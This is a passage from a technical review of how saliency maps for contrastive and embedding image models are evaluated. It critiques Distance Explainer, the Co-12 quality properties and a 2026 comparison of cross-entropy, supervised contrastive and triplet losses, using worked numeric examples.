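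Baniecki and colleagues rescale their curves so that the fully masked pair is 0% and the original pair is 100%. This works for an image and a caption because they remain different kinds of input when masked. It would fail for two images in a shared encoder, where the masked pair has the highest possible similarity, so higher similarities would get lower percentages.

### Distance Explainer

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) returns to altering one input. The method compares an image with a fixed reference, which is in effect a corpus of one example. It covers parts of the image with random RISE-style masks and records the cosine distance between the two embeddings for each mask.

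Its new step is to rank the masks by these distances. RISE would use the distances as weights, but Meijer and Bos found that they typically differed by less than 0.0001, which made the weights nearly equal. By default, they take 1,000 masks, add up the 10% that leave the image closest to the reference and subtract the 10% that leave it farthest away. The map therefore has two colours, one for regions that bring the image closer to the reference and one for regions that push it away. When a bee was compared with a fly, the wings brought the images closer and the stripes pushed them apart.

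Meijer and Bos's deletion curves for the bee and the fly support only half of such a map. Deleting the least fly-like pixels first brought the bee much closer to the fly, as expected from the map. Deleting the most fly-like pixels first should have moved it away, but the distance changed little, about as much as with random deletion. They explain that the network was already confident that the image showed a bee. Even if they are right, the test doesn't support the "closer" half of the map, and the curves cover only one pair of images.

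The results of the weight-randomisation test are also mixed. Meijer and Bos shuffled the weights of VGG-16 and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. When they shuffled the layers cumulatively, starting from either end, the correlations stayed between −0.27 and 0.30, so the map depends on the trained network as a whole. When they shuffled one layer at a time and left the others intact, the correlation was about 0.1 for each of the first three layers but 0.92 for the fourth, and it averaged about 0.5 from the fourth layer to the sixteenth. They describe the correlations as low in all versions of the test, which doesn't fit these figures. A correlation of 0.92 could mean that the map is insensitive to that layer, or that shuffling it hardly changed the distances. Measuring the distances again after shuffling would show which explanation is right.

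The masking settings can also change the map. When a photograph of a car was compared with the caption "a bicycle", masks that left at most 10% of the image visible highlighted the wheels, while masks that left 20% to 90% visible highlighted the body of the car. A wheel on its own may well look like part of a bicycle, so the maps can both be accurate for the masked images they came from.

For contrastive models, the main limitation is the choice of embeddings. In all the comparisons between two images, Meijer and Bos used the 1,000 class probabilities of an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the embedding, because each coordinate has a known meaning, which made the results easier to interpret. The coordinates of a contrastive embedding have no such known meaning. Their only tests on a contrastive model used CLIP to compare images with captions, and for those they give example maps but no deletion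 curves or randomisation scores.

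## Which properties an explanation should have without classes

The three views also differ on what makes a map good. Arrighi and colleagues score maps against the outline of the object in the photograph, while Sammani and colleagues refuse to. There is no agreed standard to settle this. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with examples, and 22% tested it on people. Another 73 measured exactly one property, often agreement with human expectation.

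Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12:

| Group | Property | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
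| | Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this outcome from others? |
| | Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it uses? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large is it? |
| | Composition | Is its format clear? |
| | Confidence | Does it state how certain it is? |
| User | Context | Does it suit the user's needs? |
| | Coherence | Does it fit what people know and expect? |
| | Controllability | Can the user change or correct it? |

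Arrighi and colleagues use five of these properties in their comparison: correctness (which they call faithfulness), continuity, contrastivity, compactness (which they call complexity), and coherence. They leave out the others because these concern presentation or need information that their data and models don't provide. That reason doesn't fit completeness very well, since Nauta and colleagues point out that a deletion curve can measure part of it.

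Faithfulness survives the loss of the class layer most easily, because pixel flipping can track any single number. The two-channel image from the earlier sections can illustrate the other four. Suppose that a cow fills its top row and grass its bottom row. Partner A is a second photograph with channel averages (4, 1), and partner B is one with averages (1, 4). Grad-CAM gives these maps:

| Target | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
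|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score for "cow" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score for "horse" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity to itself | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Similarity to partner A | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity to partner B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

### Continuity

To measure continuity, Arrighi and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, compute a second map and compare it with the first. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on the normalised pixel values. For CIFAR10 this is slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels, so a person would not notice it. They compare the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing:

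$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average values of the two maps, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ their variances and $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Identical maps score 1, and maps with opposite patterns score below zero.

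The "cow" map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is (1, 0.25, 0, 0). If noise changes it to (1, 0.35, 0.1, 0), the SSIM between the two maps is 0.98, computed with the four cells as one window and without the constants in the formula.

This measure works without classes, because one can add noise to an image and recompute the map for any target. For a pair, one also has to decide whether to add noise to one image or both. Sammani and colleagues measured the continuity of their gradient methods on self-supervised models with a different score, maximum sensitivity, which is higher when noise changes the map more. Smooth-Grad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, should give steadier maps than the plain gradient multiplied by the input. Its maximum sensitivity was lower on the smaller SimCLRv2 (1.208 against 1.386) but higher on SimSiam (2.534 against 2.306), so continuity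 depends on the model as well as the attribution method.

A map that stays stable under noise is only desirable if the model's output is stable too. If noise moves an image to a different part of the embedding space, a faithful map should change. Nauta and colleagues cite work showing that one should first check whether the model's output stayed the same. For an embedding, one could check whether the noisy image's embedding is still very similar to the original's.

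Continuity also doesn't measure whether the map depends on the model. A map that always shows the same bright spot in the centre has a perfect SSIM of 1. Continuity is useful only in a map that has also passed a faithfulness test or the weight-randomisation test.

### Contrastivity

To measure contrastivity, Arrighi and colleagues compute the SSIM between the map for the predicted class and the map for a different, randomly chosen class. A low value is good here. The "cow" and "horse" maps in the table have an SSIM of about −0.68.

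Blank areas shared by two maps raise their SSIM. In a window where both maps are zero, only the constants remain in the formula, so the SSIM is 1. Two maps that each highlight a tenth of an image, with no overlap, and are zero elsewhere can therefore score about 0.8. Compact maps tend to score better on continuity and worse on contrastivity, which matters when comparing models whose maps differ in compactness.

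Rescaling also hides that the "horse" map peaks at 2 and the "cow" map at 4, because both peak at 1 afterwards. Nauta and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the map for a class that isn't in the picture should be empty.

Without classes, something else has to vary:

- With a corpus, one can replace the pictures of cows by pictures of horses and keep the foil. Exchanging corpus and foil would not be a useful test, because it only reverses the sign of the target.
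- With a pair, one can change the partner. The maps for partners A and B have an SSIM of about −0.63, and the brightest cell moves from the cow to the grass.
- With self-similarity there is nothing to vary, so one image has one map. Eigen-CAM has the same limitation.

Nauta and colleagues also list a test of contrastivity that needs no second target. Researchers retrain the model on randomly assigned labels and check that its maps change. This test works for supervised contrastive models because their loss uses labels, and it can show whether self-similarity maps depend on the labels.

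A low SSIM is not always desirable either. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort questions about a classifier by what the user compares the prediction with and by how broad the category is. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" are different questions. Fur texture may separate the two breeds without helping to separate dogs from cats. If the foil consists of random pictures, a map made with a corpus of huskies and one made with a corpus of Shih-tzus may both rightly highlight the same muzzle.

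Elisha and colleagues argue that each kind of question needs its own deletion test. To compare classes A and B, they use a map of what favours B over A. They black out the image pixels that the map ranks highest, in steps from 10% to 90%, and plot the probability of A minus the probability of B at each step. The area under the curve is high if A is far ahead after the removals. But A could have been far ahead before any pixels were removed, so the score partly reflects the model's confidence. Their three tests for groups of classes avoid this problem by measuring changes from the intact image.

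Iterated Integrated Attributions came first in the comparison of two classes on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, scoring 25.07 to Grad-CAM's 22.64. On CDROP, an older contrastive test, it came third of five. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but the two tests may measure different things. Three of these researchers also helped develop Iterated Integrated Attributions. The two-class comparison carries over to embeddings if one replaces the two class probabilities with the mean similarities to the corpus and to the foil.

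### Complexity

Arrighi and colleagues measure complexity by entropy. They divide the map by its sum, so that the scores $\tilde e_j$ of the $d$ pixels add up to 1, and compute

$$CM = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} \tilde e_j \log \tilde e_j.$$

The entropy ranges from 0, when one pixel has the whole score, to $\log d$, when all pixels have equal scores. This maximum is 6.93 for a CIFAR10 image and 10.82 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so values from the two collections are not comparable. A drop of 0.4 means the map is spread over about a third fewer pixels, since $e^{-0.4}$ is 0.67. In the example, the "cow" map divides its score 0.8 to 0.2 and has an entropy of 0.50.

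Rescaling can also change a map's entropy. The self-similarity map (6, 7, 4, 8) has an entropy of 1.36. Arrighi and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before they evaluate it, which subtracts the lowest value. This makes the map proportional to (2, 3, 0, 4) and lowers its entropy to 1.06. Subtracting the lowest value makes sense for a method such as RELAX, which gives even irrelevant regions a positive score, but in this map the lowest value is a real contribution of 4 to the similarity.

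Entropy also ignores where the pixels are. A hundred bright pixels scattered over the image have the same entropy as a hundred in one block, though a person would find the block much easier to read. Nauta and colleagues list entropy under covariate complexity, as a measure of how noisy an explanation is, and measure compactness by size.

Compactness is calculated from the map alone, so removing the class layer doesn't affect it. But a compact map is better only if the evidence is also compact. In the climate comparison by Fan and colleagues, the differences lay in low ocean clouds and storm tracks, which cover large parts of the globe. A map confined to one small region would have scored better despite being wrong.

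Nauta and colleagues mention a measure that avoids this problem by counting how many features one must remove before the model's decision changes. The count is small only if the model relies on few features. For an embedding, one could count the pixels removed before the photograph becomes more similar to the foil than to the corpus, or before a face-verification system stops accepting a pair.

### Coherence and the dispute over localisation

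Arrighi and colleagues measure coherence only on ImageNet-S50, which comes with segmentation maps, that is, masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to the object. They use two measures. The pointing game gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. Attribution localisation gives the share of the map that lies inside it:

$$AL = \frac{\sum_j s_j e_j}{\sum_j e_j},$$

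where $e_j$ is the score of pixel $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The formula that Arrighi and colleagues print only counts the pixels inside the object with a positive score, but they describe the measure as a precision, which fits the version above.

The maps in the example get these scores if the mask covers the cow, which fills the top row:

| Target | Highest cell on the cow? | Share of the map on the cow |
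|---|---|---|
| Class score for "cow" | Yes | 1 |
| Similarity to itself | No | 0.52 |
| Similarity to partner A | Yes | 0.81 |
| Similarity to partner B | No | 0.37 |

The network and the photograph stay the same, so the scores differ only because the maps explain different things. Partner B mainly activates the channel that responds to grass, so a map of what Partner B shares with the first photograph should highlight grass.

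Sammani and colleagues reject localisation tests because, they argue, a classifier must locate an object to name it, while a similarity model only has to find what two images share. Their maps highlight a flamingo's back or the area around a wolf's eye, and rarely a whole animal. The argument is strongest for self-supervised training, where a positive pair consists of two altered copies of one photograph. If the photograph shows a cow in a meadow, both copies may include the meadow, and a model that uses it to match them does what the loss rewards. Scoring the model's saliency map against a mask of the cow would then penalise the map for accurately highlighting the meadow.

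Part of their objection doesn't apply to the two measures above. A map confined to the cow's eye gets a perfect score on both, because neither requires the map to cover the whole object. The same map would fail a test of overlap with the full mask. Their exemption for classifiers is also too generous. Nauta and colleagues repeat a well-known example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so labels the animals without locating them.

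Arrighi and colleagues assume, as Selvaraju and colleagues did, that a model should concentrate on the object when its task is to classify it. There is a stronger argument for this assumption in supervised contrastive training than the one they give. The positives include different photographs with the same label, taken in different places, and the object is most of what these photographs have in common. A model that relied on one particular meadow could not place all images of cows close together. Arrighi and colleagues also apply the same masks to all three losses, so the standard, though imperfect, is the same for every model.

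The argument is weaker when backgrounds correlate with labels. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, the supervised loss also rewards using the grass. A low score may then reflect a fault in the model rather than in the map.

Whether a mask is appropriate therefore depends on the target. For the class score "cow", the outline of the cow is a sensible standard if the result is read as a judgement on the model and the map together. For a corpus, the mask should cover what the corpus shares and the foil lacks. This is the cow if the corpus shows cows in many places, and the cow with its meadow if it shows them only in meadows. For a pair, the masks should cover the matching parts in both images. Self-similarity has no natural mask, because any part of the picture may have shaped the embedding. So Arrighi and colleagues can defend their masks for Grad-CAM maps of the class score, but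 less easily for Eigen-CAM, which has no target.

A saliency map with a fixed bright spot in the centre would also score well on coherence whenever photographers centre their subjects. The map is perfectly continuous and can be arbitrarily compact, so only faithfulness and contrastivity would show that it is a poor explanation.

### Requirements specific to embeddings

Explanations of embeddings must meet some requirements that don't apply to classifiers, or that apply to them in a different form. One is that rotating the embedding space should not change the saliency map. This resembles the consistency requirement, which Arrighi and colleagues left out because networks trained on the same data often learn different features. That reason doesn't apply here, because two networks that differ only by a rotation have learned the same features.

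Crabbé and van der Schaar's invariance proof for self-similarity also covers a corpus with a foil and the similarity of a pair, since both depend only on inner products. The class score is invariant because its probe is attached to the backbone, so rotating the projection head's output cannot affect it. But an invariant target isn't enough if the attribution method depends on how the network computes that target. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Crabbé and van der Schaar criticise for this dependence, may therefore produce different maps even when the similarity does not change.

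The scores should also add up to the target minus a baseline. This property, called completeness, is narrower than the Co-12 property of the same name and depends mainly on the attribution method. Crabbé and van der Schaar list Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLift as complete and the plain gradient as incomplete. The baseline is the target's value on a reference input for Integrated Gradients and the target's average value for SHAP, so the scores from two complete methods can add up to different totals.

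In the example, the map of the first photograph's similarity to partner A adds up to 16 (the table's values are already divided by the four positions), and so does the map drawn on partner A. Each map accounts for the whole similarity, so adding them would count it twice. A second-order method such as BiLRP avoids this by giving one score to each pair of regions.

The last requirement is symmetry. If one encoder processes both images, the similarity of a cow to a horse equals the similarity of the horse to the cow, so swapping the photographs should swap their maps and change nothing else. BiLRP and Interaction-CAM meet this requirement. Averaged Transforms generally does not, because Sammani and colleagues alter only the second image when averaging the gradients. That may be appropriate when one image is an altered copy of the other, but it is harder to justify for two unrelated photographs.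 If the encoders differ, as in MoCov3 or CLIP, the two inputs have different roles and the requirement does not apply in this form.

The table sets the properties against the four main targets. "Measurable" means that a test exists, and not that maps do well on it.

| Property | Class score from a probe | Similarity to itself | Corpus minus foil | Similarity of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable, by altering one image or both |
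| Continuity | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable, with noise in one image or both |
| Contrastivity | Vary the class | Nothing to vary | Vary the corpus or the foil | Vary the partner |
| Complexity | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable for each map |
| Coherence | Mask of the object | No natural mask | Mask of what sets the corpus apart | Masks of matching parts |
| Same map after rotation of the embedding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
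| Scores add up to the target | With a complete method | With a complete method | With a complete method | With a complete method, but separate maps count the similarity twice |
| Symmetry | Does not apply | Does not apply | No, since only the image varies | Yes, if the method treats both images alike |

The entries for rotation and for adding up assume that the attribution method responds only to the target's values and derivatives. One could make most of the same measurements with a single coordinate of the embedding as the target, and test contrastivity by choosing another coordinate. Such a target fails on rotation, but none of the five properties in the comparison by Arrighi and colleagues would have detected this failure.

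## Cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and triplet models compared

Arrighi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether contrastive training changes the quality of saliency maps, in a paper accepted at the XAI World Conference in 2026. They expected contrastive training to improve the maps, especially their faithfulness, continuity and contrastivity, because contrastive losses separate the classes well in the embedding space.

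The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, each with cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss and the triplet loss. They used five random seeds for each combination, for 30 networks in total. From the last convolutional block of each network, they computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class, as well as Eigen-CAM maps.

### Training and accuracy

The networks differ in more than the loss. These are the main settings, with the accuracy that each kind of network reached (the optimiser is the rule that updates the weights):

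| | CIFAR10, cross-entropy | CIFAR10, supervised contrastive | CIFAR10, triplet | ImageNet-S50, cross-entropy | ImageNet-S50, supervised contrastive | ImageNet-S50, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 200 | 500 | 500 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | SGD | AdamW | RAdam | RAdam |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
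| Accuracy (%) | 95.32 ± 0.10 | 94.83 ± 0.12 | 94.68 ± 0.17 | 89.17 ± 0.38 | 85.85 ± 0.29 | 82.55 ± 0.64 |

The supervised contrastive networks also trained on more heavily altered images. On CIFAR10, they trained on random crops as small as a fifth of the picture, colour changes and some greyscale copies, while the cross-entropy networks' images were altered only by mirroring and shifts of a few pixels. On ImageNet-S50, the contrastive and cross-entropy networks both trained on random crops and mirror images, but only the contrastive networks' images were also altered with colour changes, greyscale and blur. Arrighi and colleagues don't state separately which alterations they used for the triplet networks.

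A network that has learned to ignore blur and colour changes may also ignore the slight noise used to test continuity. The experiment therefore compares three training procedures that differ in more than the loss. Training cross-entropy networks on the same altered images would show how much the loss contributes.

Cross-entropy gave the most accurate networks on both datasets. The differences were small on CIFAR10, but on ImageNet-S50 the triplet networks misclassified 17.5% of the images and the cross-entropy networks 10.8%. Khosla and colleagues, however, had found that the supervised contrastive loss consistently gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy. With the larger ResNet-200, it reached 81.4% accuracy on the full ImageNet, 0.8 percentage points above the best published figure for that network. The contrastive networks of 2026 may therefore be less accurate than their loss allows.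 Arrighi and colleagues list the unequal accuracies as a limitation because the differences may affect the explanations.

### Faithfulness

The table gives the averages over the five runs for every property except coherence. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.03 for any entry.

| Measure | Grad-CAM, cross-entropy | Grad-CAM, supervised contrastive | Grad-CAM, triplet | Eigen-CAM, cross-entropy | Eigen-CAM, supervised contrastive | Eigen-CAM, triplet |
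|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR10** | | | | | | |
| Pixel-flipping area (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Continuity, SSIM (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Contrastivity, SSIM (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| Complexity, entropy (lower is better) | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 6.15 | 6.00 | 6.05 |
| **ImageNet-S50** | | | | | | |
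| Pixel-flipping area (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Continuity, SSIM (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Contrastivity, SSIM (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | – | – | – |
| Complexity, entropy (lower is better) | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 | 9.66 | 9.40 | 10.04 |

The supervised contrastive networks have the smallest pixel-flipping area with both methods and on both datasets. With Grad-CAM, their area is about a quarter smaller than the cross-entropy networks' area on CIFAR10 and about 40% smaller on ImageNet-S50. The five runs differed by about 0.01, so random seeds can't explain gaps of 0.07 and 0.10.

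This finding stands, although the printed formula would reverse it by measuring the drop in the prediction instead of what remains. The numbers show that the formula is wrong. Once every pixel is removed, all images look the same to a network, so it gives them all the same class probabilities. The images belong to 50 classes in similar numbers, so the probability of the originally predicted class must then average about 1 in 50. The prediction therefore loses nearly all its value by the end of the curve. If 0.10 were the area of the drop, almost all of that loss would have to come in the last few steps, long after the pixels that the map ranks highest were removed. An area of 0.10 under the remaining prediction is what one would expect from a useful map.

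Arrighi and colleagues caution that the gap does not necessarily mean that cross-entropy networks have less faithful maps, since contrastive networks may be more robust to damaged images. An earlier study co-written by one of them, *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024), guarded against this problem by blacking out random rectangles during training, so that images with missing pixels would not be new to the networks. The 2026 comparison's training settings include no such step.

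### Compactness and continuity

The supervised contrastive maps are also the most compact, as measured by entropy, in every comparison. On CIFAR10, the average Grad-CAM map of a cross-entropy network has the same entropy as a map spread evenly over 89% of the pixels, compared with 80% for the triplet loss and 58% for the supervised contrastive loss. On ImageNet-S50, the shares are 54%, 47% and 33%, in the same order. A map spread over 89% of an image hardly distinguishes one region from another, so on CIFAR10 the supervised contrastive loss replaces a nearly useless map with one that is still broad. Arrighi and colleagues name sparseness as a second measure of complexity but report no values for it.

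For continuity, the size of the advantage depends on the dataset and the method. It is largest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50, where the supervised contrastive loss scores 0.61 and cross-entropy scores 0.38. With the same method on CIFAR10, the scores are 0.57 and 0.54. This smaller difference is at most suggestive, because it is about three times its standard error (the typical error of an average or of a difference between averages) over five runs, and rounding to two decimals could have changed it by up to a third in either direction.

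Blur and colour changes in training might explain some of the gain on ImageNet-S50. But if the triplet networks were trained with the same changes, these can't explain all of it, because those networks' continuity was only 0.39.

### Contrastivity

The contrastivity results did not match what Arrighi and colleagues expected. On ImageNet-S50, the maps for two different classes resembled each other most in the supervised contrastive networks (0.34) and least in the cross-entropy networks (0.20). On CIFAR10, the scores were very close to zero for all three losses.

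Empty maps could also produce a score this close to zero. The second map explains a randomly chosen class that is usually absent from the picture. If the classifier's evidence is all against that class, the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. Suppose the first map averages 0.5 in some window and the second is empty. With the usual constants, the first factor of SSIM is then 0.0001/(0.25 + 0.0001), about 0.0004, so the window's score is close to zero. If most of the second maps were empty, the CIFAR10 scores show little about how well each network's maps tell classes apart. Arrighi and colleagues don't report how often the second map was empty.

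On ImageNet-S50, compactness may have affected the result, since blank areas shared by two maps raise their SSIM. The supervised contrastive maps are the most compact and the most alike across classes, followed by the triplet maps and then the cross-entropy maps. Continuity follows the same order. The contrastive networks' better continuity and worse contrastivity may therefore both come partly from shared blank areas. Computing SSIM only where at least one of the two maps is above zero would show how much of each difference remains.

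### The triplet loss and the two methods

The triplet results differ between the two datasets. On CIFAR10 the triplet networks had a smaller pixel-flipping area than the cross-entropy networks, and their Eigen-CAM maps were the most stable (0.80). On ImageNet-S50 they had the largest pixel-flipping area with both methods and the least stable Eigen-CAM maps (0.45).

This experiment does not isolate the cause of the reversal, because the network, image size, optimiser and number of classes all changed together. One possible cause is that fewer positives were available to form triplets with each anchor. A batch of 256 images from ten classes contains about 26 images per class, whereas a batch of 512 from 50 classes contains about ten. The triplet networks' low accuracy on ImageNet-S50 also suggests that this training run went less well.

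With Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50, the triplet maps were slightly more compact than the cross-entropy maps and about equally stable, so Arrighi and colleagues are a little too harsh in describing them as poor on all measures. On CIFAR10, the average entropy of the triplet Grad-CAM maps was 6.71, much closer to cross-entropy (6.81) than to the supervised contrastive loss (6.39). This gives little support to their description of the triplet maps as substantially more focused, which they based on a few sample pictures.

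Their preference for Grad-CAM over Eigen-CAM is also based on narrower evidence than they suggest. Eigen-CAM maps were more compact in all six comparisons and more stable in five. Grad-CAM had a smaller pixel-flipping area on ImageNet-S50, by 0.01 to 0.03, but no advantage on CIFAR10. They also give a better reason for preferring Grad-CAM, which is that it can explain any class the user chooses.

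### Coherence

Arrighi and colleagues say their coherence results are too noisy to support any conclusion. For example, they report Grad-CAM pointing-game scores of 0.84 ± 0.37 for the cross-entropy networks and 0.67 ± 0.47 for the triplet networks. The two scores would be indistinguishable if the ± values were uncertainties of the averages, but these values are almost certainly something else.

The pointing game counts each image as a hit or a miss, as *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes. For a score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation from image to image is

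$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{here}\quad \sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} = 0.37.$$

All six published spreads for the pointing game match this formula within rounding. The caption of the results table calls them standard deviations over five runs, which is hard to believe because they are so large. Even four perfect runs and a fifth with a hit rate of 0.2 would average 0.84 with a standard deviation of only 0.36. No other score of these networks varied by more than 0.03 between runs.

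The uncertainty of an average is the spread between images divided by the square root of the number of images, so it is much smaller than the spread itself. Arrighi and colleagues don't state how many images they used. In *ImageNet-S*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) divide ImageNet-S50 into 64,431 training, 752 validation and 1,682 test images. They publish the masks for the validation images and for ten training images per class, but keep the test masks on an evaluation server. Arrighi and colleagues therefore most likely used the 752 validation images, even though they refer to the test split. Wilfling and colleagues, who used the same two coherence measures, counted 615 images with masks.

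With 752 images, the standard error of the cross-entropy score is 0.37/27.4, or about 0.013. The table applies the same calculation to the differences, each followed by its standard error:

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet | Supervised contrastive minus cross-entropy | Triplet minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.01 ± 0.019 | −0.17 ± 0.022 |
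| Pointing game, Eigen-CAM | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.03 ± 0.020 | −0.21 ± 0.022 |
| Attribution localisation, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.05 ± 0.013 | −0.08 ± 0.014 |
| Attribution localisation, Eigen-CAM | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 | −0.03 ± 0.014 | −0.17 ± 0.014 |

The calculation treats the scores of two networks as independent, but they come from the same images, so the true standard errors of the differences are probably smaller. With 615 images, all the standard errors would be about 11% larger.

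The triplet maps are clearly less coherent than the cross-entropy maps, by about 6 to 12 standard errors depending on the measure.

The only solid difference between the supervised contrastive and cross-entropy networks is in coherence, the share of the map that falls on the object. With Grad-CAM, it is 68% for the contrastive networks and 63% for the cross-entropy networks, a difference of almost four standard errors. These errors cover the choice of images but not the variation between training runs, which Arrighi and colleagues don't report for coherence. That variation would have to be about 0.034, more than for any other score in the experiment, to bring the difference below two standard errors. With Eigen-CAM, the cross-entropy networks have the higher coherence, but the difference is borderline. The pointing game shows no reliable difference with either method, so the evidence doesn't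 establish a general advantage for either loss.

In their closing paragraph, Arrighi and colleagues write that contrastive training especially improves coherence and complexity. The claim about coherence contradicts their own discussion and is wrong for the triplet loss. For the supervised contrastive loss, it holds only on one of the two measures with one of the two methods. Their abstract fits the data better, because it lists faithfulness, complexity and continuity as the improved properties.

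The lower accuracy of the triplet networks explains some of their poor coherence, but probably not most of it. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that a saliency method can only do as well in the pointing game as the classifier it explains. The triplet networks misclassified 6.6 percentage points more images than the cross-entropy networks. If the maps of correctly classified images were equally good in both, these extra errors could lower the hit rate by at most 6.6 points, but the gap measured with Grad-CAM is 17 points. Higher accuracy also doesn't always come with more coherent maps. Wilfling and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a ResNet-50, and the most accurate of them had less coherent maps than the ResNet-50, although the difference in architecture may have contributed.

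The hit rates of 0.84 and 0.85 are also less impressive than they look. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre of the image gives surprisingly high accuracy in this game. Arrighi and colleagues cropped their test images around the centre and give no score for a map that always points there, so we don't know how much of the 0.84 comes from finding the object.

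### Replication

No independent replication of the comparison or published reply to it seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest earlier experiment is in *ExCon*, where Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They kept only the 45% of pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest and measured how far the probability of the class fell. The probability fell less in networks trained with their masks than in ordinary supervised contrastive networks, and the same held when they kept 15% or 30% of the pixels. They included no network trained with cross-entropy, so their experiment cannot confirm or contradict the main finding of Arrighi and colleagues.

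## Whether lower pixel-flipping scores show more faithful maps

In all four comparisons, the supervised contrastive networks trained by Arrighi and colleagues had smaller pixel-flipping areas than the cross-entropy networks. A map affects this area only by setting the order in which pixels are removed. The area also depends on the network's confidence on the intact image, its response to missing pixels, and how much of the image its output depends on. These factors are the same for two maps of one network, so the map with the smaller area has the better order. If the maps explain different networks, one area can be smaller even though neither map is better.

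### Starting confidence and fragility

The invented values below illustrate both problems. The reference network has the curve from the earlier deletion example. The less confident network's probability is 0.7 times the reference network's at every step, and the fragile network's probability collapses as soon as any pixels are missing.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
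|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, map order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Reference, random order | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.455 |
| Less confident, map order | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.193 |
| Less confident, random order | 0.63 | 0.525 | 0.385 | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.319 |
| Fragile, map order | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.155 |
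| Fragile, random order | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.165 |

The reference network and the less confident network lose the same share of their probability at each step, so their maps are equally good, but the less confident network's area is 30% lower. Dividing each area by the starting probability removes the difference, since 0.275/0.90 and 0.193/0.63 are both about 0.306. With real probabilities this correction is only approximate, because every network's curve ends near chance level, regardless of its starting confidence.

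The fragile network has the smallest area of the three, but little of that is due to its map, because a random order does almost as well. Subtracting the map's area from the random-order area gives 0.180 for the reference network, 0.126 for the less confident one and 0.010 for the fragile one. The first two still differ because the subtraction doesn't correct for starting confidence. Dividing the difference by the starting probability corrects for this, and gives 0.20 for both the reference network and the less confident one, and 0.01 for the fragile one.

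However, a corrected score of 0.01 doesn't prove that the fragile network's map is bad, because the test has little power on such a network. A curve that starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.05 has an area of at least 0.135 with these steps, so even a perfect map could beat the random order by only 0.03.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

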